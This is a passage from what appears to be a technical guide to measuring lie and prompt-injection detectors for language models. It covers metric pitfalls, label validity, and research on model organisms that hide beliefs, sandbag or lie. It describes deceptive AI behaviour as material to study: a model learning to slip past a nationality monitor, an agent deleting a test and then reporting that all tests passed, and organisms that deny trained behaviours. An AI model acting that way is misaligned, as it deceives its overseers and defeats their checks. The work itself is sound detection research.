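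In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to limit this called the reusable holdout. The builder submits detectors to a program that holds the test data and compares each detector's training score with its test score, adding some random noise to the comparison. If the scores differ by less than a set tolerance, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test data. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before the builder needs a new test set.

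In the coin-toss example, nearly all the training and test scores would be close to 50%. The program would return the training score almost every time, so the builder could not learn which detectors to reverse. The method is less suited to a deception dataset of 200 replies, because noise large enough to protect so few examples could also hide the differences the builder wants to see.

A simpler precaution is to use the test set once. Before running the AgentDojo test, Gao fixed the layers, the averaging method and the thresholds, and set a minimum of 40 positive cases. The test produced only 38, so he reported it as having insufficient support and did not add cases. The monitor that averaged activations had the highest AUROC, but Gao had designated it as secondary in advance and did not make it the primary monitor after seeing the results.

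Gao also shows why an improvement found after looking at the test results needs a new test. Using data about whether a model would refuse a request, he trained a probe specifically to rank well at low false positive rates. This raised recall at the 10% threshold from 77.8% to 81.1% but lowered overall AUROC. He called the finding exploratory because he had already seen the test results. A separate version for the 5% threshold, with its design fixed beforehand, lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

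Repeated testing may do less harm than in the coin-toss example. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for years, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and those that did better on the old test sets had an even larger lead on the new ones. If those leads had come from overfitting to the old test sets, they should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy mainly to the new images being slightly harder.

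That result is reassuring for large test sets and for models that make similar mistakes. With 10,000 test examples and an accuracy of 0.90, the best of 20 equally good, independent variants looks only 0.006 better than it is. With 200 examples, about the size of several of the deception datasets that Natarajan and colleagues used, the best variant looks 0.04 better than it is.

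## Benchmarks that contain no examples of the behaviour

A team cannot learn whether its detector finds the target behaviour from a test set with no positives, even if it tests the detector only once, on fresh text from a new source. A test set can easily lack positives when the behaviour is rare. For example, a team might run its lie detector on 1,000 real conversations, and reviewers might then find no lies in any of them. Other test sets are all-negative by design, because researchers collect harmless prompts to measure how often a detector raises false alarms. Such sets are useful, but several common metrics are either undefined on them or easily mistaken for evidence of detection.

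### Each metric without positives

If there are no positives, the detector can neither catch nor miss any, so TP and FN are both zero. Recall becomes 0/0, and F1 becomes

F1 = 2 · 0 / (2 · 0 + FP + 0) = 0/FP.

This is 0 after a single false alarm and 0/0 with none. The table shows the results for n harmless examples.

| Metric | No false alarms | k false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0/0 | 0/0 |
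| Precision | 0/0 | 0 |
| F1 | 0/0 | 0 |
| AUROC | undefined | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | undefined | undefined |
| False positive rate | 0 | k/n |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 − k/n |

AUROC is undefined on a benchmark with no positive examples because it is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive example scores higher, and there are no such pairs. Baygin and colleagues list average precision as undefined for these benchmarks.

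F1 can't rank detectors on a benchmark that contains no examples of the behaviour. A detector that flags one of 1,000 harmless replies scores 0, and so does a detector that flags all 1,000. Such a benchmark can only measure the false positive rate, and accuracy is 1 minus that rate.

### How a detector that flags nothing can score 1

A detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 1 on a benchmark with no positives. Accuracy is badly misleading even when positives are merely rare. In a constructed example by Baygin and colleagues, 100 of 10,000 cases are positive. A rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.990, while a model that catches 80 of the 100 positives has an accuracy of 0.949. Balanced accuracy correctly ranks the model higher, at 0.875 compared with 0.500 for the rule. But it can't be computed when there are no positives, because it depends on recall.

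Weighted F1 has the same fault but is harder to recognise. It treats each class in turn as the positive class, computes an F1 for each, and weights them by the number of examples. On an all-negative set the real positive class has a weight of zero, which leaves the F1 for recognising harmless text. With a false positive rate of f, this is

weighted F1 = 2(1 − f)/(2 − f).

On a benchmark that contains only harmless text, the F1 score for the harmless class is 1 for a detector that flags nothing, 0.995 for one with a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.67 for one that flags half of the texts. A reader who sees "F1 = 0.995" would probably assume that the detector had detected some examples of the behaviour.

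Macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight, can drop from 1 to 0.5 because of one false positive. By default, the *f1_score* function in the Python library scikit-learn averages only over classes that appear in the labels or the predictions. If the detector flags nothing, only the harmless class appears, and macro F1 is 1. If it flags one example in 1,000, the average also includes the positive class, which has an F1 of 0, and macro F1 falls to 0.50. Baygin and colleagues give a similar example with three possible classes, one of them absent, where macro F1 is 0.667 if the software infers the classes from the data and 0.444 if the user lists all three.

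Software also has to return something for 0/0. By default, scikit-learn returns 0 with a warning, but its zero_division setting can change this to 1 or to "not a number". Averages leave out "not a number" values. With the setting at 1, a detector that flags nothing gets an F1 of 1 and every other detector gets 0. F1 then depends only on whether the detector raised any false alarms, which is more likely on a larger test set. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a 61% chance of scoring 1 on 500 harmless examples, but a 0.7% chance on 5,000.

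Neither 0 nor 1 is the right value for an undefined result, because neither measures detection. Pries and colleagues assign undefined results the worst value the metric can take, so that no classifier can benefit from making a metric undefined. That suits their comparison of baselines, but it gives every detector an F1 of 0 on an all-negative set. Baygin and colleagues' code returns "not a number" whenever a denominator is zero, which is the safest option because readers can see that the score is missing. They also recommend reporting the library, its version and the setting. Versions can define F1 differently. In an older page of scikit-learn's documentation, F1 is undefined whenever precision or recall is undefined, while in the current page it is undefined only if TP, FP and FN are all zero.

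### Averaging over slices

Many reports divide a benchmark into slices, such as topics or source datasets, and average F1 over them. If some slices have no positives, the value assigned to 0/0 can change the average more than any realistic improvement to the detector would.

Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.6 on each of three slices, and two more contain only harmless text. The first column of numbers is for the case where the detector flags nothing in those two.

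| Rule for 0/0 | No false alarms in either | False alarms in one | False alarms in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the slice | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Set F1 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Set F1 to 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The detector finds the target behaviour equally well in all nine cells. Under the second rule, one false alarm in each slice with no examples of the behaviour cuts the average from 0.76 to 0.36, even if those slices contain thousands of other examples.

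Some builders skip all-negative slices whether or not the detector raises false alarms there. The average then stays at 0.60 but leaves out part of the harmless text. Goehausen and Sousa, for example, say that Gate's average over 16 datasets skips single-class datasets where F1 is undefined. Two of the datasets contain only harmless prompts, and Gate's published rates imply about 23 false alarms on them, so F1 is defined there and equals 0. But the reported average of 95.7% must leave both out, because two zeros among 16 datasets would limit it to 87.5%.

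The omission matters because those two datasets account for about 40% of the harmless prompts but roughly 70% of Gate's false alarms. Goehausen and Sousa do report the two separately, as the share of prompts left unflagged (97.3% and 98.6%). The false positive rates are therefore 2.7% and 1.4%, both above the 1% limit that Gate meets on the pooled data.

Adding up the counts across slices before computing F1 avoids having to choose a rule for slices with no positives. Suppose that in each of the example's three slices with positives, the detector catches 30 positives, misses 20 and raises 20 false alarms, and that it raises 15 false alarms in each of the two all-negative slices. The totals are 90 caught, 60 missed and 90 false alarms, so F1 is 180/330 = 0.55. The more false alarms an all-negative slice has, the more it lowers F1, and an all-negative slice with none leaves F1 unchanged.

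### All-positive benchmarks

The opposite fault is a benchmark made up entirely of positives, such as a published list of attacks. False alarms are then impossible and precision is 1 for any detector that flags at least one example. With recall R,

F1 = 2R/(1 + R).

On a dataset where every example is malicious, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 1. F1 is also higher than recall unless recall is 0 or 1, so it makes weak detectors look better. A recall of 0.25 gives an F1 of 0.40, and a recall of 0.50 gives 0.67. On HarmBench, one of the all-malicious datasets in Fomin's benchmark, the Llama probe's recall of 42.8% would give an F1 of 0.60.

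If a builder calls harmless text the positive class, an all-negative benchmark becomes all-positive, and the F1 formula gives the same flattering result as weighted F1. The choice of positive class can also make a large difference when both classes are present. Baygin and colleagues show that swapping the labels in one table of 1,000 cases raises F1 from 0.727 to 0.984.

The false positive rate can't be measured on an all-positive set, just as recall can't be measured on an all-negative one. Without the false positive rate, the possible values of F1 in deployment vary widely. With a recall of 0.9 and 1% positives, F1 could be anywhere from 0.02, if the detector flags all harmless text, to 0.95, if it flags none. It is more honest to report recall, alongside a false positive rate measured at the same threshold on harmless text of the kind the detector will be used on. Goehausen and Sousa use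 recall as the main metric for their all-attack datasets.

### Cross-validation folds with few or no positives

Cross-validation can create test sets without positives even when the full dataset contains plenty. If 20 positives fall at random into ten equal folds, the chance that at least one fold gets none is about 79%. The chance is 37% with 30 positives and 5% with 50.

Stratified folds, which each get the same share of positives, normally prevent all-negative folds, but they can't when related examples have to stay together. If all the positives come from four scenarios and each scenario must stay in one fold, at least one of five folds will be all-negative. Leaving out one dataset at a time can have the same result. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (Varanka, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests classifiers of brief, involuntary facial movements this way on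 six datasets. One dataset has no clips of a raised upper eyelid and only one of a raised cheek. In that fold, F1 for the eyelid movement would be 0 or undefined, and F1 for the cheek movement would depend heavily on one clip.

Even folds that contain positives can distort an average. *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) showed that researchers and software packages combine F1 across folds in incompatible ways, and that the method is usually not reported. In one of the paper's examples, a text classifier is tested on four folds, each with 4 positives and 372 negatives.

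| Fold | Positives caught | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

The average F1 across the folds is 0.67. Adding up the counts first gives 10 caught, 6 missed and an F1 of 20/26 = 0.77. Some software skips fold 2 because the classifier flagged nothing there, which leaves precision undefined, and this raises the average to 0.89. Skipping is wrong in this case because the fold contains four positives and the classifier missed them all, so F1 is defined and equals 0.

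Forman and Scholz compared ways of calculating F1 by simulating ten-fold cross-validation a million times on 1,000 cases, with a classifier whose true F1 they had set. Calculating F1 from counts pooled across the folds was almost unbiased. When positives were rare, averaging the folds' F1 scores underestimated the true value if undefined scores were counted as zero, and overestimated it if those folds were skipped.

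Averaging F1 over folds gives too low a score partly because missing one more positive lowers F1 by more than catching one more raises it. If a fold has four positives and the classifier raises no false alarms, catching two positives gives an F1 of 0.67, catching one gives 0.40, and catching three gives 0.86. For a classifier that should catch two on average, the drop of 0.27 is larger than the gain of 0.19, so chance variation between folds lowers the average. Adding up the counts from all folds before computing F1 cancels most of this variation. Varanka and colleagues found a significant downward bias on an earlier benchmark of facial movements, where each fold held the clips of one person, about six or seven on average. They therefore compute F1 from all folds together.

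Pooling isn't always the right choice, because it gives the largest folds the most influence. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes a case with one fold of 10 examples and one of 90, where average F1 is 0.733 and pooled F1 is 0.796. According to the guide, pooled metrics describe performance on a random held-out observation, while an equal-weight average may suit a study in which every group matters equally. A team that cares equally about five kinds of attack has good reason to use an equal-weight average, so that the most common kind doesn't dominate. It can avoid undefined values by averaging recall over only the slices that contain positives and the false positive rate over only those that contain negatives.

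For AUROC, Forman and Scholz recommend the opposite, which is to compute it within each fold and average the results. In one example, the four folds scored 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, an average of 92%, but sorting all the scores into one list gave only 80% because the four classifiers used different scales. This advice can't be followed for folds with a single class, where AUROC is undefined. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of probes for malicious prompts, compares the attacks in each all-attack dataset with a shared pool of harmless prompts, so that AUROC is defined for every attack dataset. According to the study, differences in scale between folds still affect the absolute values, so it relies on changes between conditions.

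### What an all-negative benchmark can establish

An all-negative benchmark measures the false positive rate, which is often useful by itself. If a monitor checks 10,000 harmless texts a day and has a false positive rate of 1%, someone will have to deal with about 100 false alarms a day.

A false positive rate can also show false alarms that a reported F1 leaves out. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for finding insider threats in a company's records, reports two language models with the same F1 of 0.80 for their verdicts. The first had a false positive rate of 0.021 on ordinary behaviour and flagged three people in total, while the second had a rate of 0.813 and flagged 41. These numbers are consistent with 48 innocent employees, of whom the first model flagged 1 and the second flagged 39. Counting those 39 false alarms would put the second model's F1 below 0.1, so the reported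 F1 must leave them out.

The false positive rate may be too coarse for a detector that can report several problems in one text. *OptArgus* (2026) describes a system that looks for errors in optimisation models written by language models. For the 484 correct cases in its benchmark, it gives the share of cases with no reported problem and the average number of reported problems per case. Two detectors that each flag 10% of correct cases would both score 90% on the first measure. If one reports one false problem per flagged case and the other reports eight, they would score 0.1 and 0.8 on the second. *OptArgus* does not present either measure as evidence that the system finds errors.

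#### Bounds on F1

The false positive rate f does put a ceiling on F1. In the earlier formula, F1 = 2rp/(rp + p + f(1 − p)), recall r is now unknown. F1 rises with r, so the extremes are r = 0, where F1 is 0, and r = 1, where

F1 = 2p/(2p + f(1 − p)).

With a false positive rate of 1% and a prevalence of 1%, the true F1 could be anywhere from 0 to a ceiling of 0.02/0.0299 = 0.67. A recall of 0.5 would give an F1 of 0.40, and a detector that flags 1% of all texts at random would score 0.01. The ceilings for other combinations are as follows.

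| Prevalence in use | False positive rate 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.996 | 0.957 | 0.690 |
| 1% | 0.953 | 0.669 | 0.168 |
| 0.1% | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.020 |

The lower limit is 0 in every cell. Testing on harmless text alone can therefore show that a detector is unfit for use, but not that it works. For example, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's comparison. If 1% of outputs contained an attack and the detector still flagged 30.1% of the harmless ones, its F1 could not exceed 0.063, even if it caught every attack.

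A low false positive rate is easy to get. A builder can reach any target by raising the threshold, and a detector with a bug that makes it always return "harmless" has a rate of exactly 0. A low rate is therefore not evidence that a detector can recognise the behaviour, because a broken detector is at least as likely to have one as a working detector.

#### Zero false alarms in n examples

A detector that raises no false alarms on a test set may still raise some in use. If its true false positive rate is f, the chance of none in n independent harmless examples is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

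(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives a limit of 3% with 100 examples, 1% with 300 and 0.1% with 3,000. This limit is one-sided. The exact two-sided 95% interval, one of the methods that Baygin and colleagues recommend for proportions, has an upper end of about 3.7/n.

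Suppose a detector flags none of 100 harmless replies. Its false positive rate could still be 3%. If 1% of replies were lies, that rate would limit F1 to 0.40 even if the detector caught every lie, and it may catch none, since the test contains no lies.

The rule assumes that the examples are independent and of the same kind as the text the detector will be used on. If 300 replies come from ten templates, n is closer to 10 than to 300, and the limit is closer to 26% than to 1% (the approximation 3/n is too rough for such a small n). A change in the kind of text can make the limit even less reliable. The guardrails in *Safe Resemblance* raised no false alarms on 192 harmless texts, which gives a limit of 1.6% under the rule, but they flagged up to 35.9% of harmless text from new templates and formats.

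### Using positives of a related behaviour

Developers may object that waiting for confirmed positives is impractical. Nobody has a large collection of deployed models caught in strategic deception, but anyone can produce roleplay lies. A detector that catches those, the objection runs, deserves some credit for the real thing. The argument has three steps:

1. The detector catches 90% of roleplay lies.
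2. Its recall on strategic deception is about the same as on roleplay lies.
3. So it catches about 90% of strategic deception.

The test supports only the first step, and only if the roleplay examples really are lies. The second step is a separate assumption about how recall carries over from one behaviour to another, and testing on more roleplay lies cannot support it.

There is evidence against assuming this premise by default. *Prompted to Discriminate* compares several kinds of attack with the same harmless prompts, leaving the tested dataset out of training each time. The Llama probe's AUROC was 98.3% on AdvBench, 95.4% on Jayavibhav, 82.8% on Mosscap and 80.9% on HarmBench. Fomin's probe caught more than twice as large a share of AdvBench as of HarmBench, even though both contain requests for harmful content and would seem to be natural stand-ins for each other. If 1% of examples were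 positive and the false positive rate were 1%, its recall would give an F1 score of 0.63 on AdvBench and 0.35 on HarmBench. A team with only one of these datasets would therefore judge its detector very differently depending on which one it had.

Stand-ins can also mislead a team about which version of a detector is better. *Prompted to Discriminate* tested different prompt suffixes. On Llama, the suffix labelled "reflect" raised AUROC from 80.0 to 88.7 on the Deepset attacks and from 80.9 to 88.4 on HarmBench, but lowered it from 82.8 to 63.4 on the password-extraction attempts in Mosscap. A team without password-extraction attempts to test on would have adopted the change and made its detector much worse at finding them.

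Estimating a detector's recall on a behaviour from its recall on related ones is easier to defend when several have been tested. If the target behaviour were a random draw from the same population as nine tested ones, recall on it would have only a one-in-ten chance of being lower than on all nine, so the lowest of the nine recalls would be a reasonable cautious estimate. But a behaviour without confirmed examples is seldom a random draw. It may be missing from benchmarks because it is subtle or because the model hides it, and either would make it harder to detect than behaviours that researchers have found examples of.

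A weaker premise, which is easier to accept, is that the target behaviour is at least as hard to detect as the stand-in. If so, a detector that catches 30% of roleplay lies will catch at most about 30% of strategic ones, and the team can reject it. A detector that catches 90% of roleplay lies passes the test, but its recall on strategic deception could still be anywhere from 0 to 90%.

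## Examples labelled positive that may not show the behaviour

A benchmark can have 1,000 examples labelled "deceptive" and still contain few real positives. Whether a reply is deceptive depends on what the model believes or intends, which nobody can observe directly. Roleplay lies, for example, can substitute for strategic deception only if they really are lies, and the label doesn't establish that they are. F1 on such a benchmark measures how well a detector reproduces the labels, which may reflect something other than deception.

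### When the text does not settle the label

Labels are easier to trust if the behaviour is visible in the text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the email contains the sentence "Forward this thread to the address below." An annotator who knows what the user asked for can decide whether that sentence is an injected instruction. Annotators may disagree about borderline emails, but they can see everything relevant to the decision.

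Suppose a model writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It may be lying, mistaken, playing a character, or repeating an answer that training fixed for questions of this kind, and the sentence is the same in all four cases. Boxo makes a similar distinction in a forum post, calling probes a reasonable tool for detecting jailbreaks but urging caution about internal deception, where the output text can't show whether the model is being deceptive.

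*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that social scientists use "construct" for a quantity that can't be measured directly and "indicator" for what they measure in its place. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. In a deception benchmark, the construct is deception and the indicator is a labelling rule, such as "the system prompt told the model to deceive, and the answer was wrong".

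Construct validity requires, among other things, that results not track something other than the construct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how a deception probe can fail this requirement. Probes that had learned to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones were applied to inserted replies that made no claim. None of these replies could be a lie, yet the probes still separated the two kinds of instruction. A high AUROC on such data may therefore come from detecting the instruction to lie.

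A benchmark should also cover all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls this content validity. After running a lie-detection contest, EleutherAI, a research group, noted that many of the lies were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals or intent. Even if every label in such a set were right, a good score would be little evidence that a detector can catch lies that fact-checking can't.

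### The argument from Google DeepMind

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception. By this they mean systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Testing such a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest.
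2. Whether an example is strategic deception depends on the model's beliefs and aims.
3. The replies that existing datasets label deceptive often have another plausible explanation.
4. So these datasets can't show whether a detector works on strategic deception.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Smith and colleagues offer three alternative explanations for an apparently deceptive reply: a conditioned response, roleplay, and a change of belief.

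An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false and would play differently against someone who could see the cards. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Some cases are harder to classify. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically. It may have been planning to get past the monitor, or it may only have learned a habit of criticising some nationalities. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its situation and see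 whether its behaviour changes.

Roleplay is a common problem because researchers use fictional scenarios to elicit deception, which is rare in models' default persona. One scenario in MASK, a benchmark of honesty published in 2025, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a rumoured breach, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro described itself snapping to attention and then assured the President that all was well. MASK would label this a lie, but the description of the agent's movements suggests that the model was writing fiction, in which case it wasn't deceiving anyone.

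Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether they would expect to see MASK's system prompts in real use. Most found them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is provisional, because a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic unless asked.

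#### Gemini and the Qwen prompt

A prompt may also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answers could be sincere. Smith and colleagues tested this by telling Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. If Gemini then says it is Qwen, a simple labelling rule would count that as a lie.

After MASK's prompts, Gemini almost always dropped the false identity and gave its real one in response to the message "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" After the Qwen prompt, it usually kept saying it was Qwen. It changed its answer only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

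Gemini might just have been obeying its system prompt. To check, Smith and colleagues changed the prompt to "Pretend you are Qwen", and Gemini then stopped roleplaying when asked. They conclude that the original prompt had changed the model's belief about its identity. This doesn't fully rule out obedience, because a request to stop roleplaying would naturally cancel an instruction to pretend but not a plain statement of identity. Either way, the label is in doubt, since a model that is only following its system prompt may not intend to mislead anyone.

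### Five proposed workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find that each is useful but incomplete.

#### Detecting known falsehoods

A detector could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues define lying this way in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025). Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the label still depends on what the model believes, and it is unclear whether fiction should count. The detector would also miss some deception, because a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, as Anthropic points out.

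In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. Under this definition, a model playing a conspiracy theorist lies when it says that the Moon landing was staged, even if the character believes it. Their reason is that users see the same false claim either way. This rule makes labels much easier to check, but good results under it do not show that a detector can detect intent.

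#### Studying deception in ordinary use

When an agent edits files or runs commands, researchers can compare its actions with its reports. If it deletes a test and then reports that all the tests passed, the deletion is evidence of what information it had when it wrote the report. But real tasks also leave more room for innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in these settings.

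#### Hoping that detectors generalise

A detector trained on simple lies may also catch strategic ones. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can verify this without confirmed examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would need such evidence before pausing a deployment because of a detector's warning. They don't claim that the detector would miss strategic lies.

Some of the replies labelled deceptive in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) may be honest mistakes. A paired version of AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 when the researchers had instructed the model to deceive, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 for deceptive replies without such an instruction. Mislabelled replies may explain some of this gap, or the detector may simply be bad at finding spontaneous lies. In the data for the 70-billion-parameter model, only 122 of 2,928 deceptive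 replies were spontaneous, so a detector that caught every instructed lie and no spontaneous ones would still have a recall of 96%.

#### Taking labels from written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But labelling only these replies as deceptive means labelling a reply honest whenever the model deceives without writing about it. The resulting test can't distinguish a detector of deception in general from one that detects only the deception a model writes about. More capable models may be able to deceive without writing down their plans.

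#### Fine-tuning a known belief into the model

Researchers can train a model organism to hold a belief and deny it. Fine-tuning on example replies directly shapes what the model says but may leave its beliefs unchanged. Another method is to train the model on invented documents that treat the belief as true, but this doesn't always work. So researchers have to check for the belief much as they would in any other model, which is harder if they have also trained the model to hide it.

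### Model organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute combined fine-tuning with labels from written reasoning. They first surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and asked what evidence there was that the models held the beliefs they appeared to lie about.

| Family | Behaviour | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Underperforms unless given a password | None beyond the behaviour |
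| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Imitates a weaker model unless given a password | None beyond the behaviour |
| AuditBench | Has one of 14 hidden behaviours and denies it | None beyond the behaviour |
| Taboo | Hints at a secret word but never says it | Training data never contains the word, but a reflex is possible |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an encoded instruction but denies being able to decode it | Training data never contains the decoded instruction, but a reflex is possible |
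| Soft-Trigger | Underperforms when the prompt contains certain phrases | Works with new phrases, but a reflex is possible |
| Gender Secret | Assumes the user's gender but denies knowing it | The assumption carries over to new tasks |

Even the evidence for Gender Secret was mixed. A model trained to believe that the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time on new tasks designed by Cooney and colleagues.

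Asking the model directly is not a reliable check either. Llama-3.3-70B, the base model for many of these organisms, sometimes gives false confessions about things nobody trained it to do. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, and it gave four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective. If a model can't report its own goals accurately, a false denial may be an error rather than a lie.

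#### Thirteen new organisms

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms of seven types from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For each type, they wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour and collected the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt. Another model made small edits to these transcripts. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the original model on the edited transcripts.

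One organism treats the user as female. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, it writes in its reasoning that the user is a woman and chooses feminine word forms. If the user asks whether it knows their gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does, but answers that it does not.

The researchers discarded any reply whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. Because a model could learn to write the reasoning without holding the belief, they also tested some model organisms on new tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. The gender organisms used the intended gender in 60% of these cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. Organisms trained to fail at English-language mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems. The researchers did not expect a perfect score, since a model could answer some of the tasks properly without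 using the belief.

#### Three detectors on prompted and trained lies

The next table compares three detectors on these organisms and on ordinary models with system prompts instructing them to lie. The Apollo probe uses the corrected threshold, and the third detector uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions.

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
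|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The drop has more than one cause. Cooney and colleagues gave the original system prompts about gender to an ordinary Qwen 3.5 to make it tell the same lies without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.50, so they fail on this kind of lie even when it comes from a prompt. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the trained organisms.

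#### Why the judge's score is partly circular

A fourth detector, a language model that read both the reasoning and the answer, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. This score is partly circular, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the belief. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. A detector that catches 54 of those 60 and none of the others has a recall of 0.54. If the researchers discard the other 40 lies before the test, the same detector has a recall of 0.90.

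The filter doesn't fully explain the judge's high score on the organisms. The judge also scored 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies from the two Qwen models, where the labels did not depend on the reasoning. On Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, it scored 0.53. The judge can evidently do well when a model writes out its reasoning, but its score on the organisms is a poor guide to how well it detects lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

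Some circularity is hard to avoid in tests of this kind, because researchers can prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says only by detecting the lie with some method. The test set therefore contains only lies that at least one method can detect. Cooney and colleagues raise the possibility that making a lie detectable in one way also makes it easier to detect in others. If so, the other three detectors' scores could also be too high.

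### A label audit of Liars' Bench

Labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons, such as a faulty answer key. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) collects lies and honest replies from several open models. In its Harm Pressure Choice setting, the user asks a multiple-choice question about hazardous knowledge, says that the answer will help with something like building a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the labelling rule, under which a reply is a lie if the letter differs from the answer the model gives under neutral conditions.

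Smith and colleagues question whether such replies are attempts to deceive. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. These replies may be refusals in which the model still followed the instruction to give a letter. They are weak evidence about Liars' Bench, which excludes Gemma from this setting because the model produced fewer than 100 lies there.

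Cooney and colleagues checked the marked answers in WMDP, the benchmark the questions come from. They used a model trained to help without refusing, which classed 20% of the marked answers as wrong. It classed another 8% of questions as ambiguous or having several right answers, and 2% as having none. Manual spot checks suggested a similarly high error rate. The researchers then used a model to check the marked answers behind Llama-3.3-70B's replies in Harm Pressure Choice. It disagreed with the marked answer for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies.

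#### The best F1 that a perfect detector could get

Suppose that every dispute is a labelling error and that the correct label is the opposite one. In a balanced set of 2,000 replies, a perfect detector would flag every real lie and nothing else, with these results:

| | Labelled lie | Labelled honest |
|---|---|---|
| Real lie, flagged | 660 | 130 |
| Honest in fact, not flagged | 340 | 870 |

Measured against the labels, it has 660 true positives, 130 false positives and 340 false negatives, so

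F1 = 2 · 660 / (2 · 660 + 130 + 340) = 0.74.

A detector that reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, would score 1. A detector can score above 0.74 on this set only by reproducing some of the wrong labels.

The real set isn't balanced. It has 134 lies and 2,000 honest replies for Llama, according to Goyal and colleagues. At the same error rates, the perfect detector would have about 88 true positives, 46 false negatives and 260 false positives, for an F1 of 0.37. Most of the loss in F1 here comes from errors in the large honest class.

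In general, let π be the share of examples labelled positive, a the share of those labels that are wrong, and b the share of negative labels that are wrong. A perfect detector then has

F1 = 2π(1 − a) / (π(2 − a) + (1 − π)b).

The table gives its F1 when both classes have the same error rate.

| Labelled positive | 1% of labels wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
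| 10% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

A builder who wants to measure F1 on data with 1% positives therefore needs extremely accurate negative labels.

#### How many of the disputed labels are wrong

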